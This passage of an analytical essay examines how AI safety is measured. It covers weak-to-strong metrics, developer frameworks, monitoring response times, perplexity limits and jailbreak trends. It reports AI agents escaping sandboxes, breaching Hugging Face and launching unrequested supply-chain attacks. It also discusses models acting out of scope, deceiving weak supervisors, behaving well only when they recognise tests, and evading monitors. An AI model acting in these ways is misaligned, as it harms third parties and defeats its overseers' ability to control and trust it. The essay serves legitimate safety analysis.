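A student that recovers 100% of the gap is as accurate as the same model trained on correct labels, but that may still not be accurate enough. If the supervisor is 60% accurate and the model trained on correct labels is 90% accurate, a deployment that needs 99% accuracy would require the student to recover 130% of the gap.

Accuracy also weights all errors equally. In an invented example with the same supervisor and ceiling as before, three student models decide which of 10,000 pieces of code are safe to run, and 1,000 of the pieces are dangerous.

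| | Student A | Student B | Student C, which approves everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous pieces approved | 2 | 500 | 1,000 |
| Harmless pieces rejected | 2,498 | 2,000 | 0 |
| Accuracy | 75% | 75% | 90% |
| Gap recovered | 50% | 50% | 100% |

Students A and B have the same gap recovered, but B approves 250 times as many dangerous pieces. Student C has a perfect score but is useless as a safeguard. Burns and colleagues prevented cases like C in their language tasks by using roughly equal numbers of yes and no answers, but this balance would not distinguish A from B. Their chess experiments include a real example of an average that hides poor results on hard cases. Models trained only on easy puzzles, with correct answers, improved on the test puzzles overall but did no better than before training, or slightly worse, on the hardest ones.

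Nobody can calculate the gap recovered on the tasks the method is for, because the ceiling requires correct labels. If people had those labels, they could train the model on them directly. A developer would have to measure the gap on tasks that people can check and assume that the result carries over. Burns and colleagues warn that this could be too optimistic, because their models had probably seen human-level answers to similar questions in pretraining, and superhuman knowledge may be harder to draw out.

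Future models may also be better at copying their supervisors' mistakes. To simulate this, the OpenAI team added the supervisor's answer to every question, so the student could repeat it. The average gap recovered fell from around 20% to 0.2%, and from around 80% to 4.6% with the extra method for language tasks. In the normal experiments, larger students copied fewer mistakes than smaller ones, which is encouraging. But those students had no special training in predicting small models, while future models will have learned from vast amounts of human writing how people think and what mistakes they make.

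Results also varied widely with the kind of mistakes in the labels, even when the team kept accuracy the same. Random mistakes did little damage, but students quickly learned mistakes that followed a simple rule, such as wrong labels on the longest questions. If human reviewers consistently overlook one type of security flaw, a student could learn to approve it. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Failure Trajectories* (2025) warns that a misaligned supervisor could pass on its misalignment in the same way, though a lack of suitable malicious data prevented a test.

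A strong model might also behave well in areas its supervisor knows about but misbehave in cases the supervisor doesn't understand, which *Super(ficial)-alignment* (2024) calls weak-to-strong deception. The correct answers would expose these errors in an experiment, but the supervisor wouldn't have those answers in real use. A model that recognised the experiment as a test and behaved well only there could recover 100% of the gap. Burns and colleagues explicitly assume in their plan that the pretrained model isn't deceptive in this way.

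### What the metric was for

Defenders of the metric can point out that nobody proposed it as a deployment test. Burns and colleagues call their methods "proofs-of-concept" and don't recommend using them yet. They write that the trust needed for high-stakes uses won't come "from strong benchmark performance alone". They propose that developers check a trained model separately, with red teaming and interpretability. The experiment is cheap, needs no human volunteers and works with any pair of models, so researchers can quickly see which ideas are worth pursuing. Anthropic chose the problem for its agents because it has a single objective score.

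Recovering 97% of the gap does not make a model 97% safe. For a single pair of models on a single dataset, gap recovered ranks methods exactly as plain accuracy does, because the supervisor and the ceiling stay the same. Its advantage should be in comparing different pairs, but there it can mislead. In an image-recognition experiment by the OpenAI team, a supervisor with 56.6% accuracy trained two students. The first reached 60.7% accuracy and recovered 57.8% of its gap. The second reached 64.2% but recovered only 41.5%, because its ceiling was much higher. Someone who needed the fewest errors should choose the second student, despite its lower gap recovered.

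### From gap recovered to a tolerable error rate

To link these experiments to risk, researchers would have to count harmful errors separately and estimate their consequences. Suppose a company's reviewing model sees 100 dangerous pieces of code a year, one in ten of those it approves causes a serious incident, and the company accepts one incident every ten years. The model may then approve at most 1% of the dangerous pieces (0.1 / (100 × 0.1)). Student A approved 2 of 1,000, so its true rate is below about 0.6% with 95% confidence, which is within the limit. Using Student B would lead to about five incidents a year.

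That bound holds only for code like the test pieces, so Le and colleagues' results are a reason to measure the harmful error rate on several unfamiliar datasets. Burns and colleagues also ask what happens when a developer trains an assistant to maximize its score from a student model, since the assistant may find bad answers that the student overrates. The harmful error rate would have to stay low after that training too.

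The hardest part of measuring the recovered gap is getting correct answers for work that the supervisors can't judge. Burns and colleagues suggest having primary-school pupils supervise today's strongest models. Adults could still check the results, and the experiment would show whether human mistakes have the same effect as a small model's. Researchers could also plant security flaws in complicated code and count how many the student misses, much as auditors do with hidden behaviours in models.

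Anthropic has since had Claude train models to do better on public benchmarks for particular failures, such as deception. The rate of deceptive answers is closer to a measure of harm than gap recovered is, but a developer would still need to estimate how often the situations tested arise in use and how much damage each deception does.

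## How developers have decided that a model is safe enough

Developers have written policies, usually called frameworks, for deciding whether a model is safe enough to release when they lack reliable estimates of harm. Stelling and colleagues scored 12 frameworks against 65 criteria. The frameworks scored low overall, as well as on defining a risk tolerance. Total scores ranged from 34% for Anthropic to 8% for Cohere, with a median of 18%. The scores cover only written commitments, and a company's actual practice may be better or worse.

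A company that adopted the best practices found among the 12 would score only 54%. It would score 75% in governance but 39% in analysing and evaluating risk, the lowest of the four areas and the one that includes setting a risk tolerance. Stelling and colleagues suggest that companies can copy committees and audits from other industries, while methods for analysing AI risk are still in development. That seems right, but companies can write down a limit without new methods, and the hard part is showing that a model stays under it.

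Most companies also leave themselves discretion by using phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for decisions as important as pausing development, and it is often unclear who has the final say. The law may encourage this vagueness. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for each violation of the developer's own framework, although Stelling and colleagues say that the legal meaning of a violation is still unclear. A company that promised to reduce risk "as appropriate" would be much harder to fine than one that promised a breach probability below 0.1%, because it would be harder to show that it had broken its promise.

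### When to add safeguards and when they are sufficient

A framework could set a number that triggers safeguards, such as the score of 60% on Cybench in Campos and colleagues' illustration. It could also set a target value for the safeguards. If it sets only the trigger, a developer must respond to the risk, but the response doesn't have to be sufficient.

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines two capability thresholds in words. A model has "High" capability if it could amplify existing pathways to severe harm, and "Critical" capability if it could open unprecedented new ones. A High model needs safeguards before deployment, and a Critical model also needs them during development. These safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk.

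OpenAI decides internally which safeguards are sufficient. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, a group of senior staff called the Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, and the company's leadership can approve or reject the recommendation. A board committee oversees these decisions. OpenAI (2026) still called the framework the foundation of its approach in May, but by August it was rewriting the document, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*.

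Other developers have used similar wording. *All the lab's AI safety plans*, a comparison from 2025, quotes Anthropic's promise to explain how it has reduced the risks from misaligned models "to acceptable levels". At Google DeepMind, company councils review and approve a response plan when a model reaches an alert threshold. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, describes early policies under which developers would halt if their safeguards were insufficient. None of these rules includes a target value. Semafor reported that the February 2026 version of Anthropic's policy no longer commits the company to pause if it lacks a significant lead over a competitor.

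Developers have good reasons to leave some room for judgement. A threshold chosen for one model may be wrong for the next, and a developer that has to meet a fixed score may start trying to improve the score rather than making the model safer. An experienced reviewer can also notice a problem that no metric covers. But outsiders can't check a judgement unless they know what would have changed it, and reviewers may forget how strict they were last time.

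### Two decisions about Astra

On 1 September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that GPT-6 Astra was its first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity. The company wrote that the model can discover new vulnerabilities in many well-defended systems and work out by itself how to exploit them, if it has suitable tools and access. Two days later, OpenAI began releasing it to selected customers with stronger safeguards than before.

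On 28 September, the UK's AI Security Institute reported a test of a pre-release version in a simulated environment, with OpenAI's cyber classifiers switched off. In 29.2% of runs, the model completed a supply-chain attack, which means tampering with software that other people rely on. Nobody had asked for the attack, and its targets were outside the scope of the task. The rate for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, was 6.3%.

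OpenAI held back a later model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Reuters, relaying the Wall Street Journal, reported that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says the model needed more time to meet the company's safety standards, but gives neither the measured rate nor the rate that would have met them. Outsiders therefore can't compare it with the released model, which had a published rate of 29.2%. OpenAI may have been right to release one and withhold the other, since classifiers protect the released model and the withheld one may have been much worse. But without the two missing rates, outsiders won't be able to tell whether an improved GPT-6.1 Astra has improved enough to be released.

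The Institute's result also seems to contradict OpenAI's chief scientist, who described GPT-6 Astra as "significantly better aligned than GPT‑5.6 Sol" in *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026). Both can be true, because completing an attack takes ability as well as willingness. For example, Sol might have tried in 42% of runs and succeeded in 15% of its attempts, while Astra tried in 36.5% and succeeded in 80%. These invented figures give exactly the reported rates of completed attacks, although Astra tried less often. Researchers need the rate of attempts to improve alignment and the rate of completed attacks to estimate harm.

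What rate would have been acceptable? The calculation is similar to the one for misuse:

Largest tolerable rate = accepted incidents / (tasks × share of attacks that other safeguards miss × chance that a missed attack does serious damage)

"Tasks" means the number of tasks a year that resemble the test. The table assumes that society accepts one serious incident every ten years and that one missed attack in ten does serious damage. All the numbers are invented.

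| Comparable tasks a year | Attacks that other safeguards miss | Largest tolerable rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1% | 100% |
| 10,000 | 1% | 1% |
| 10,000 | 10% | 0.1% |
| 1 million | 1% | 0.01% |

With 100 such tasks a year, either model would be acceptable. With 10,000 tasks and safeguards that miss 1% of attacks, Astra would cause about three serious incidents a year and Sol about two every three years, both far over the limit. Sol's 6.3% rate isn't acceptable just because the model was already in use, for the same reason that a competitor's model is a poor baseline. To show that a new model's attack rate was below 1%, a developer would need about 300 independent runs with no attacks.

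### What the Hugging Face incident tested

In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation escaped their sandbox, an isolated environment meant to contain them, and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The incident is a rare chance to compare a developer's tests with how its models behaved outside those tests.

The tests in OpenAI's framework were poorly suited to predicting the July attack. They measured what a model could do and whether safeguards would stop people from misusing it, but nobody was misusing the model then. Good results on hacking tests implied that the agents could carry out such an attack, but gave no probability that the agents would try or that the sandbox would fail. A low attack success rate would not have helped either, because it measures how well a model refuses harmful requests from people.

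OpenAI also applied the framework's strictest rule too late. It required safeguards during development only for Critical models, and it didn't classify any model as Critical until September. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were running on an unreleased model. The Free Press Journal reported that Anthropic also found its models had breached real systems during evaluations, so the danger of testing a model before release wasn't limited to OpenAI.

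Even a test of obedience could have been misleading if it had reported only an average score. According to Pachocki, the agents respected a rule against manipulating people but took other actions that were out of scope. An evaluation that mostly covered rules like the one against manipulation would have given the model a high score.

In principle, a metric could be calibrated against incidents. If models that scored 6% in a test caused one serious incident per million tasks, and models that scored 29% caused five, a regulator could use that relationship to choose a target score. This would require several models to be given the same test and then used in comparable ways, with enough incidents to estimate the rates.

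Such records are far too sparse. If an attack like the one on Hugging Face happens once in a year of testing, the 95% confidence interval for the underlying rate runs from one attack in 40 years to more than five a year. Comparing two models is just as difficult. If they carry out the same number of tasks and one causes three incidents while the other causes one, the first model's true rate could, at the same confidence level, be anywhere from a quarter of the second's to more than 150 times as high.

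A longer list of incidents doesn't necessarily make risk easier to estimate. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California has sued OpenAI, and that the state's attorney general called the Hugging Face incident just one of 80 that showed a "loss of control". Eighty incidents would be enough to estimate a rate fairly well if people agreed on what counts as a loss of control and knew how many tasks the agents had carried out. Without the number of tasks, 80 incidents could mean a very unsafe system or a very widely used one. The list also leaves out any incident that nobody noticed, and the 80 may be spread across several models with different safeguards.

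Developers also change their systems after an incident, as they should, which makes the old data less relevant. After July, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards successful results, for two weeks on models intended for release. It also delayed its largest planned run while it used smaller ones to check the models' behaviour and its safeguards. A year of records might therefore cover several different systems, each with very few incidents.

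Small failures happen more often than catastrophes, so they are a better source of data. But nobody knows how many sandbox escapes correspond to one catastrophe. Pilots and engineers learned from minor faults over decades, while aircraft changed slowly, whereas AI developers replace their models within months.

### The numbers that OpenAI does publish

OpenAI has given several exact figures for how quickly it can notice and stop a misbehaving model. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes the alert system from August, and IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* and Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* report later details.

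| Step | Time |
|---|---|
| Target for alerting staff after the system notices a concern | 30 minutes |
| Time staff have to show that an alert is false before they are expected to pause the activity | 30 minutes |
| Stopping a research model's further output after a command | 35 seconds |
| Detecting a real escape to the internet in September | Within 15 minutes |
| Start of a person's review of that alert | 3 minutes later |

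The first of these systems runs classifiers on the model's activations at every token and passes possible problems to automated investigators. OpenAI estimates that this adds 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models.

A response time is easier to link to harm than most safety metrics, because it has to be shorter than the time an attack takes. Business Today reports that OpenAI replayed the records of the July incident with its new monitoring. In the replay, the system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents escaped, more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. Even if staff had taken another 30 minutes to decide, they would have had more than a day left before the breach.

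The replay is weaker evidence than the times make it seem. The engineers already knew about the attack when they expanded the monitoring, and agents that faced a better monitor might have hidden their actions. A system that raised an alarm on every run would also have passed, so the false alarm rate matters as much as the speed. The September escape is better evidence because the system had to detect it as it happened. A model in training used a configuration error to get limited access to the live internet, and OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days.

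A response within an hour is good enough for an attack that takes 30 hours, but a faster attack could be over before anyone reads the alert, and the next model may well be faster. To justify a 30-minute target, OpenAI would need to estimate the shortest time in which its agents could do serious damage, which it can't do from one slow attack.

### Safety cases for training

In September, OpenAI moved towards requiring a safety case before training continues. Anthropic published sketches of safety cases in 2024 and wrote that a safety case's conclusion would ideally be a bound on the probability of catastrophe. Developers could compare such a bound directly with a risk threshold.

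OpenAI's less ambitious *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls for structured safety documentation before anyone continues a frontier reinforcement learning run, and describes full safety cases as "an aspirational north star". The company doubts that they can be as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because models become more complex in unexpected ways at each new level of ability. This is a fair concern, but it is also a reason to keep a larger margin of safety, which can't be measured without a limit on risk.

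The guidelines cover alignment training, containment and monitoring. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that developers should avoid rewarding models for cheating on their tasks, attack their own sandboxes to find gaps, and keep records of agents' actions where nobody can alter them. Developers should also track how often models recognise that they are being tested, and set "specific blocking thresholds". The article gives no figures for these thresholds.

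Such a threshold could matter a great deal. OpenAI has found that awareness of being in an evaluation has already influenced the results of alignment tests. Suppose a model behaves perfectly whenever it recognises a test and behaves as it would in real use when it doesn't. Then:

Rate in real use = measured rate / (1 − share of tests recognised)

If a model misbehaves in 2% of all tests but recognises 80% of them and behaves well in those, its misbehaviour rate in real use is 10%. A target for measured misbehaviour is therefore incomplete unless the developer also limits test awareness. A measured rate of zero is even less informative, since a model that recognised every test would score zero however it behaved in real use.

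IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* describes OpenAI's proposal that several senior managers should review the safety case for a training run, and that each should be able to veto the run. The managers should also answer for the safety case and any incident, including in their performance reviews. If nobody confirms a high-priority alert in time, the affected run should pause automatically.

Giving every reviewer a veto is stricter than the Preparedness Framework, under which leadership can overrule its advisers. The most cautious reviewer effectively sets the standard. That protects against a single careless manager, but the standard changes whenever the reviewers change. The reviewers also all work for a company that loses money when training stops.

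The September guidelines cover only reinforcement learning. OpenAI's post of 18 November adds the later stages, from research in sandboxes through internal use by employees to public release, with a safety review before each step. During research, the company relies mainly on sandboxes and monitoring, and now trains frontier models without live internet access. Once a model has wider access, OpenAI relies more on the model's alignment and product controls.

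At each stage, OpenAI asks whether the combined protections are "sufficient for the model's capabilities and access". Linking the required protection to the model's access makes sense, because a model with no internet connection can do less damage than one that can read employees' messages. OpenAI also wants several layers of protection, so that if one fails, others can still prevent harm. The benefit depends on how often the layers fail together, and OpenAI gives no figure for that.

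Outside assessors will examine part of this reasoning. On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with METR and three other organisations, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes Apollo's plan to put six people inside the company for four months to assess four claims about subversion, meaning a model covertly working against its developers:

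- Training did not reward it.
- Strong tests and red teaming do not bring it out.
- Models have not attempted it during internal use.
- Monitors could detect the reasoning behind it.

The second and third claims in effect set a target of zero, because one clear case of subversion would refute them. If the assessors find none, they will have an upper bound on how often it happens, and that bound will depend on how many independent tests they ran. The fourth claim needs a number even more, because no monitor detects everything. Apollo will publish its conclusions, and OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information but not unfavourable findings. thezvi welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that they have less access than Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September, when he agreed to match Anthropic's pledge of employee-like access.

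### A capability limit based on perplexity

On 22 November, Pachocki proposed that all developers commit to not crossing common limits "based on perplexity and other measurements" until their ability to understand and monitor AI reaches "a certain concrete milestone" (The Standard, *OpenAI scientist proposes industry AI limits tied to model intelligence metric*). He expects that AI could help drive fundamental advances in training methods as soon as 2027, and that progress might then outpace monitoring. Rosario (2026) points out in *OpenAI's chief scientist proposes industry limits on AI development* that Pachocki did not specify the first limit or when it might take effect.

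Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. It is the exponential of the model's average loss per token:

Perplexity = e^loss

A model that always gives the correct next token a probability of one in four has a perplexity of 4, as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. A perfect predictor would score 1. A lower perplexity means better prediction, so a limit on capability would be a minimum perplexity.

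Perplexity is attractive because developers can calculate it for any language model, and it doesn't run out of difficult questions as benchmarks do. But the values are hard to compare. Suppose two models each give the correct next word a probability of 1 in 16. If the first treats every word as one token, its perplexity is 16. If the second splits every word into two tokens and gives each a probability of 1 in 4, its perplexity is 4. The second model looks better, although both predict the words equally well. To compare values, companies would have to agree on a unit and a set of texts, and keep those texts out of the training data.

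InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that Pachocki concedes that laboratories are hard to compare and that perplexity misses improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. A company could therefore stay within a perplexity limit and still make its model far more capable. OpenAI has published its perplexity scores over time, but they come from the company's internal code, so outsiders can't verify them.

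On 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, extended the idea to the whole industry, proposing that developers demonstrate "sufficient safeguards" before they pass each capability threshold. OpenAI considers perplexity, used alongside other evaluations, the most promising basis for the thresholds, and proposes that the criteria for passing the first one focus on monitorability. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) notes that the post doesn't specify where the first threshold should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

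Perplexity would be a trigger in this scheme, and monitorability would need the target value. OpenAI defines monitorability as how reliably monitors can detect mistakes or unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. Putting it first is sensible, because a developer that can see what its models are doing can correct other failures. It is also urgent. In September, Pachocki wrote that OpenAI was becoming less able to rely on reading its models' written reasoning. The models now mix reasoning with messages to people and other AI systems, are better at manipulating their own reasoning, and can do more without writing any reasoning down.

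The required detection rate can be calculated if the inputs are available. Suppose agents carry out a million tasks a year and attempt something seriously harmful in one out of 10,000, or 100 times a year. One in 20 undetected attempts causes a serious incident, and society accepts one incident every ten years. The monitor may then miss at most 2% of the attempts (0.1 / (100 × 0.05)). If a more capable model made ten times as many attempts, the monitor could miss only 0.2%, so a detection rate that was high enough at one capability threshold would be too low at the next.

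To confirm a miss rate below 2%, a developer could plant 150 harmful attempts and check that the monitor catches all of them, but real attempts may be harder to detect. The developer would also have to limit false alarms. If the monitor wrongly flagged 1% of the million tasks, staff would receive about 27 false alarms a day and about one real alarm every four days.

Altman and Brockman want common standards partly because, they say, the September pause came "at a real competitive cost." They also say they don't know whether other laboratories apply comparable standards. A shared limit would reduce this disadvantage only if companies could tell when a competitor had broken the limit. In a September essay, Pachocki suggested that outside auditors, government agencies or international bodies could enforce mandatory safety bars, but the November post doesn't specify who would enforce them.

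OpenAI accepts that interpreting shared standards "will inevitably require some degree of judgment". Until developers agree on a detection rate, almost everything would depend on judgement. Two companies at the same perplexity limit could get the same result on the same monitoring test and reach opposite conclusions about whether to continue, without either breaking the rule.

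## Why a trend gives no date without a target value

Under OpenAI's proposal, developers would stop at a capability limit until their monitoring of AI reached a certain milestone. The length of the wait would depend on how good the monitoring is now, how fast it is improving and how good it has to be. Researchers can measure the first two. Without the third, nobody can say whether the wait would be six months or ten years, because the forecast date is when the trend reaches the target value.

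### One trend and several dates

Consider a developer whose red team runs whole campaigns against its safeguards. Today 20% of the campaigns succeed, and this attack success rate halves every six months. The numbers are invented, and the calculation assumes that the halving continues at the same pace. The time until the rate reaches a target is:

Time to target = halving time × log₂(current rate / target value)

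The logarithm gives the number of halvings. Starting from 20%, reaching 5% takes two halvings, or one year. Reaching 0.1% takes 7.6 halvings, or about 3.8 years, and reaching one in a million takes 17.6, or about 8.8 years. The table also shows a faster and a slower trend.

| Target value | Rate halves every 4.5 months | Every 6 months | Every 7.5 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.8 years | 1 year | 1.3 years |
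| 1% | 1.6 years | 2.2 years | 2.7 years |
| 0.1% | 2.9 years | 3.8 years | 4.8 years |
| 1 in a million | 6.6 years | 8.8 years | 11 years |

In this example, the choice of target affects the date more than the uncertainty about the slope that forecasters usually worry about. With the same six-month halving time, the dates for the loosest and strictest targets in the table are almost eight years apart. If forecasters know the halving time only to within 25%, the date for the 0.1% target could be anywhere from 34 to 57 months away, a spread of nearly two years.

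More testing would narrow the range of slopes but not the range of targets, which depends on how many people attack, how much damage they do and how much harm society accepts. Each tenfold disagreement about one of those inputs moves the date by 20 months. For example, the estimates for lone biological attackers gave tolerable breach probabilities from about 0.1% down to 0.0004%. On the six-month trend, the developer would reach the first in 3.8 years and the second in 7.8 years.

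The dates for stricter targets also depend on extrapolation. If the red team runs 100 campaigns on each new model, it will see no successes in most of its tests once the success rate has fallen well below 1%, which happens within three years.

### When the target moves

Using a fixed target value means assuming that people will attack the assistant as often in five years as they do now. Suppose the 0.1% target came from accepting one success among 1,000 misuse campaigns a year. If the number of campaigns doubles every year and society still accepts only one success a year, the target falls to 0.05% after one year and 0.025% after two. The attack success rate halves twice a year but the target halves only once, so the gap between them closes half as fast. They meet after 7.6 years instead of 3.8, at about five in a million.

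In general, if the rate halves every h years and use doubles every d years:

Time to target = log₂(current rate / today's target) / (1/h − 1/d)

If use also doubles every six months, the denominator is zero and the rate never reaches the target. Each new model would be twice as hard to break as the one before, but 200 campaigns would still succeed every year.

The slope of the trend matters much more when the target is moving. If use doubles every year, the target is reached in 4.6 years with a halving time of 4.5 months, and in 12.7 years with one of 7.5 months. A developer whose safeguards improve only a little faster than its user base grows therefore can't forecast a date with any confidence, even if everyone agrees on how much harm is acceptable.

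The target also tightens if misuse attempts become more likely to succeed. If models double the chance of success each year while use also doubles, the two together cancel a six-month halving. The target can also loosen. Better vaccines or better-defended hospitals would reduce the damage per attack, and if that damage halved every year while use doubled, the 0.1% target wouldn't change. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* makes the related argument that strong defences on the most capable systems can't prevent all misuse but can delay it, which creates an "adaptation buffer" in which society prepares.

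### Hours of expert work

The same institute (AISI) has the best-known repeated measurements of safeguards. Its red team looks for a universal jailbreak and records how long an expert needs to find one that gets answers nearly as good as those of a model without safeguards. For requests about biological misuse, this took 10 minutes on one leading system and more than seven hours on another, a fortyfold difference between systems released six months apart. The expert only had to find and apply an already public attack on the first system, but had to invent one for the second.

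Three more sets of figures come from a talk Davies gave in December 2025 and from OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5, a model released in April 2026.

| System | Requests | Expert time to a universal jailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier leading system | Biological misuse | 10 minutes |
| Leading system released six months later | Biological misuse | Over 7 hours |
| One model, two kinds of request | Biological misuse | About 5 hours |
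| | Other harmful requests | About 10 minutes |
| Latest models from two providers | Not stated | About 30 minutes and about 5 hours |
| GPT-5.5 | Cyberattacks | 6 hours |

Only the first two rows form a series, and two points are weak evidence of a growth rate. If the time an expert needs grew 42-fold every six months, it would reach 80 hours, or two working weeks, about four months after the second system came out. If it doubled every six months, it would reach 80 hours after 21 months. The GPT-5.5 result doesn't show which rate is right because it concerns cyberattacks, which companies have defended against less heavily than biological misuse.

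The forecast date also depends on the starting point. For a target of 80 hours and a doubling every six months, a forecast gives two years if it starts from five hours and four and a half years if it starts from ten minutes, even though both starting points describe the same model. AISI acknowledges that progress "can seem rapid or very muted" depending on the systems and categories measured. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* describes the change as "a roughly 40-fold improvement". That is fair for the time an attack took in the best-defended category, but it does not mean that risk fell fortyfold, because the difference between ten minutes and seven hours would hardly matter to someone ready to spend months on an attack.

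Davies calls the time to an attack "a pretty rough metric". One difficulty is that attackers improve too. His team has found that it develops more sophisticated attacks each time defenders make progress. A safeguard that takes an expert seven hours to break in 2026 is therefore stronger than one that took an expert seven hours in 2025. If the red team keeps its methods fixed, the series shows how the defences have changed, but it overstates the protection against attackers with newer methods. If the team uses its newest methods each time, the series is closer to the real threat, but it may rise slowly even while the defences get much better. A target taken from a threat model should be compared with times measured using the newest methods.

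AISI's chapter on safeguards doesn't give a number of hours that would be enough, and AISI warns that its report "should not be read as a forecast". AISI expects a novice to need far longer than its experts but doesn't estimate how much longer. A developer would need that estimate to compare the experts' seven hours with the more than two weeks that the novice in the misuse threat model is willing to spend.

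The adaptation buffer suggests an upper limit on the target value, although AISI doesn't state this limit. According to external data that AISI cites, models that anyone can download lag four to eight months behind the best proprietary ones. Safeguards on a hosted model are useful only until an equally capable model without safeguards is available for download. A novice who would need more than eight months to get past them could wait for that model instead, so strengthening them further would add little. Eight months is a possible target, though open to debate, and it would rise if the gap between open and proprietary models widened.

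OpenAI has released models after such tests without giving a target number of hours either. AISI took six hours to develop a jailbreak of GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI supplied. OpenAI then changed the safeguards several times, but a configuration error prevented AISI from verifying the final version. OpenAI's advisory group found that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. That decision may have been right, since the group also had evidence that the final version blocked every serious jailbreak verified by outside red teams. But the system card doesn't explain whether six hours was a reason for concern or for confidence, or whether 60 hours would have changed the decision.

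The system card for the next model, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6*, contains a similar figure. To prepare for future models that could help experts create new biological threats, OpenAI had red-teamers try six tasks that stand in for such work. The safeguards caught 93.5% of the key prompts. OpenAI calls this an early result and is working to improve it. If the 6.5% that got through halved every six months, it would fall below 1% in about 16 months and below 0.1% in about three years. OpenAI hasn't published how low that share would need to be for such a model.

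In a foreword to Bengio, Clare and colleagues' International AI Safety Report (2026), the Indian minister Ashwini Vaishnaw describes the world's frameworks for managing AI risk as "still immature, with limited quantitative benchmarks".

### Anthropic's goal for 2027

Unlike AISI, which publishes measurements without a date, Anthropic set a date for its best-known interpretability goal but no measurement. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025), Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company wanted to reach the point where "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. The date is also slightly ambiguous, since "by 2027" could mean before the year begins or before it ends.

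The larger uncertainty is what "reliably" and "most" mean. Suppose a model could have ten kinds of flaw. One tool finds six of them 95% of the time and never finds the other four, while a second finds each of the ten 60% of the time. The second has the higher average, 60% against 57%, but only the first reliably detects most problems. The first would still be the worse tool if one of the four flaws it can't find were a tendency to deceive the model's developers.

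In the earlier example, an audit had to find 99% of hidden flaws. A tool that found 51% would also find "most" of them, but it would let through about 50 times as many bad models as society accepted.

Different target values also lead to very different dates. Suppose that an interpretability tool found 58% of flaws, as the best tool in AuditBench did, and that the share it missed halved every year. It would already meet a target of finding most flaws, but it would take about two years to reach 90% and more than five to reach 99%.

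Amodei's essay contains a second date. He would "bet strongly" that within 5 to 10 years, so between 2030 and 2035, interpretability will be a sophisticated and reliable way to diagnose problems "in even very advanced AI", which he compares to an MRI scan. He had the same research available when he wrote both dates. They differ partly because a company's goal is more ambitious than a bet, but much of the difference must come from how capable interpretability has to be to meet each description.

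The 2027 goal seems to be based more on need than on a trend. Amodei thought that AI systems equal to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027, and he considered it basically unacceptable to be ignorant of how they work. That is a good reason to want the tool by then, but it isn't evidence that it will be ready.

The essay does give figures a forecaster could extrapolate. Anthropic had found more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, and Amodei thinks even a small model may contain a billion or more, so researchers had found at most about 3%. If the number found grew tenfold each year, they would have them all in about 18 months. But Amodei asks what anyone would do with a complete set, and concedes that there is "still a gap from abstract theory to practical value". Even finding 100% of the features wouldn't meet a target for detecting problems.

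He describes an experiment that comes closer. One team at Anthropic deliberately gave a model a flaw, such as a habit of exploiting loopholes in its tasks, and several other teams had to find it. Multiple teams succeeded, and some of them made good use of interpretability tools. Repeating the test with many flaws would yield a detection rate, and Anthropic could have set its 2027 goal as a target for that rate.

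When a goal has no number, people interpret it in their own way. *Anthropic wants to decode AI by 2027* (Gülen, 2025) accurately reports the goal of detecting most problems, but its headline implies a much more ambitious one. In 2027, a reader who remembers the headline could call the goal a failure, while Anthropic, judging by the essay, could call it a success.

Some researchers doubt that anyone could show the strict version had been met. *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, an online essay, argues that neither interpretability nor tests of outward behaviour will be highly reliable alone. Researchers can find evidence that a model is deceptive, but proving that it isn't is very hard because they can't know what they have missed. The essay therefore treats interpretability as one useful component among several.

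The target for interpretability depends on what other tests a developer runs. If those tests already catch 90% of dangerous tendencies, interpretability needs to catch only 90% of the rest to bring the total to 99%, though that is harder if both methods tend to miss the same flaws. So catching "most" dangerous tendencies might be plenty for one developer in 2027 and far too little for another.

Amodei can reasonably answer that a research goal doesn't need a pass mark. The goal "reliably detect most model problems" focuses a team on finding flaws instead of counting features, and any percentage set in 2025 would have been a guess. He also thought it was too early for laws to require such scans, because "it's not even clear what a prospective law should ask companies to do". But he expects formal versions of these tests to become a key part of how developers test and deploy the most capable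 models. Whoever runs them will have to decide which results stop a release.

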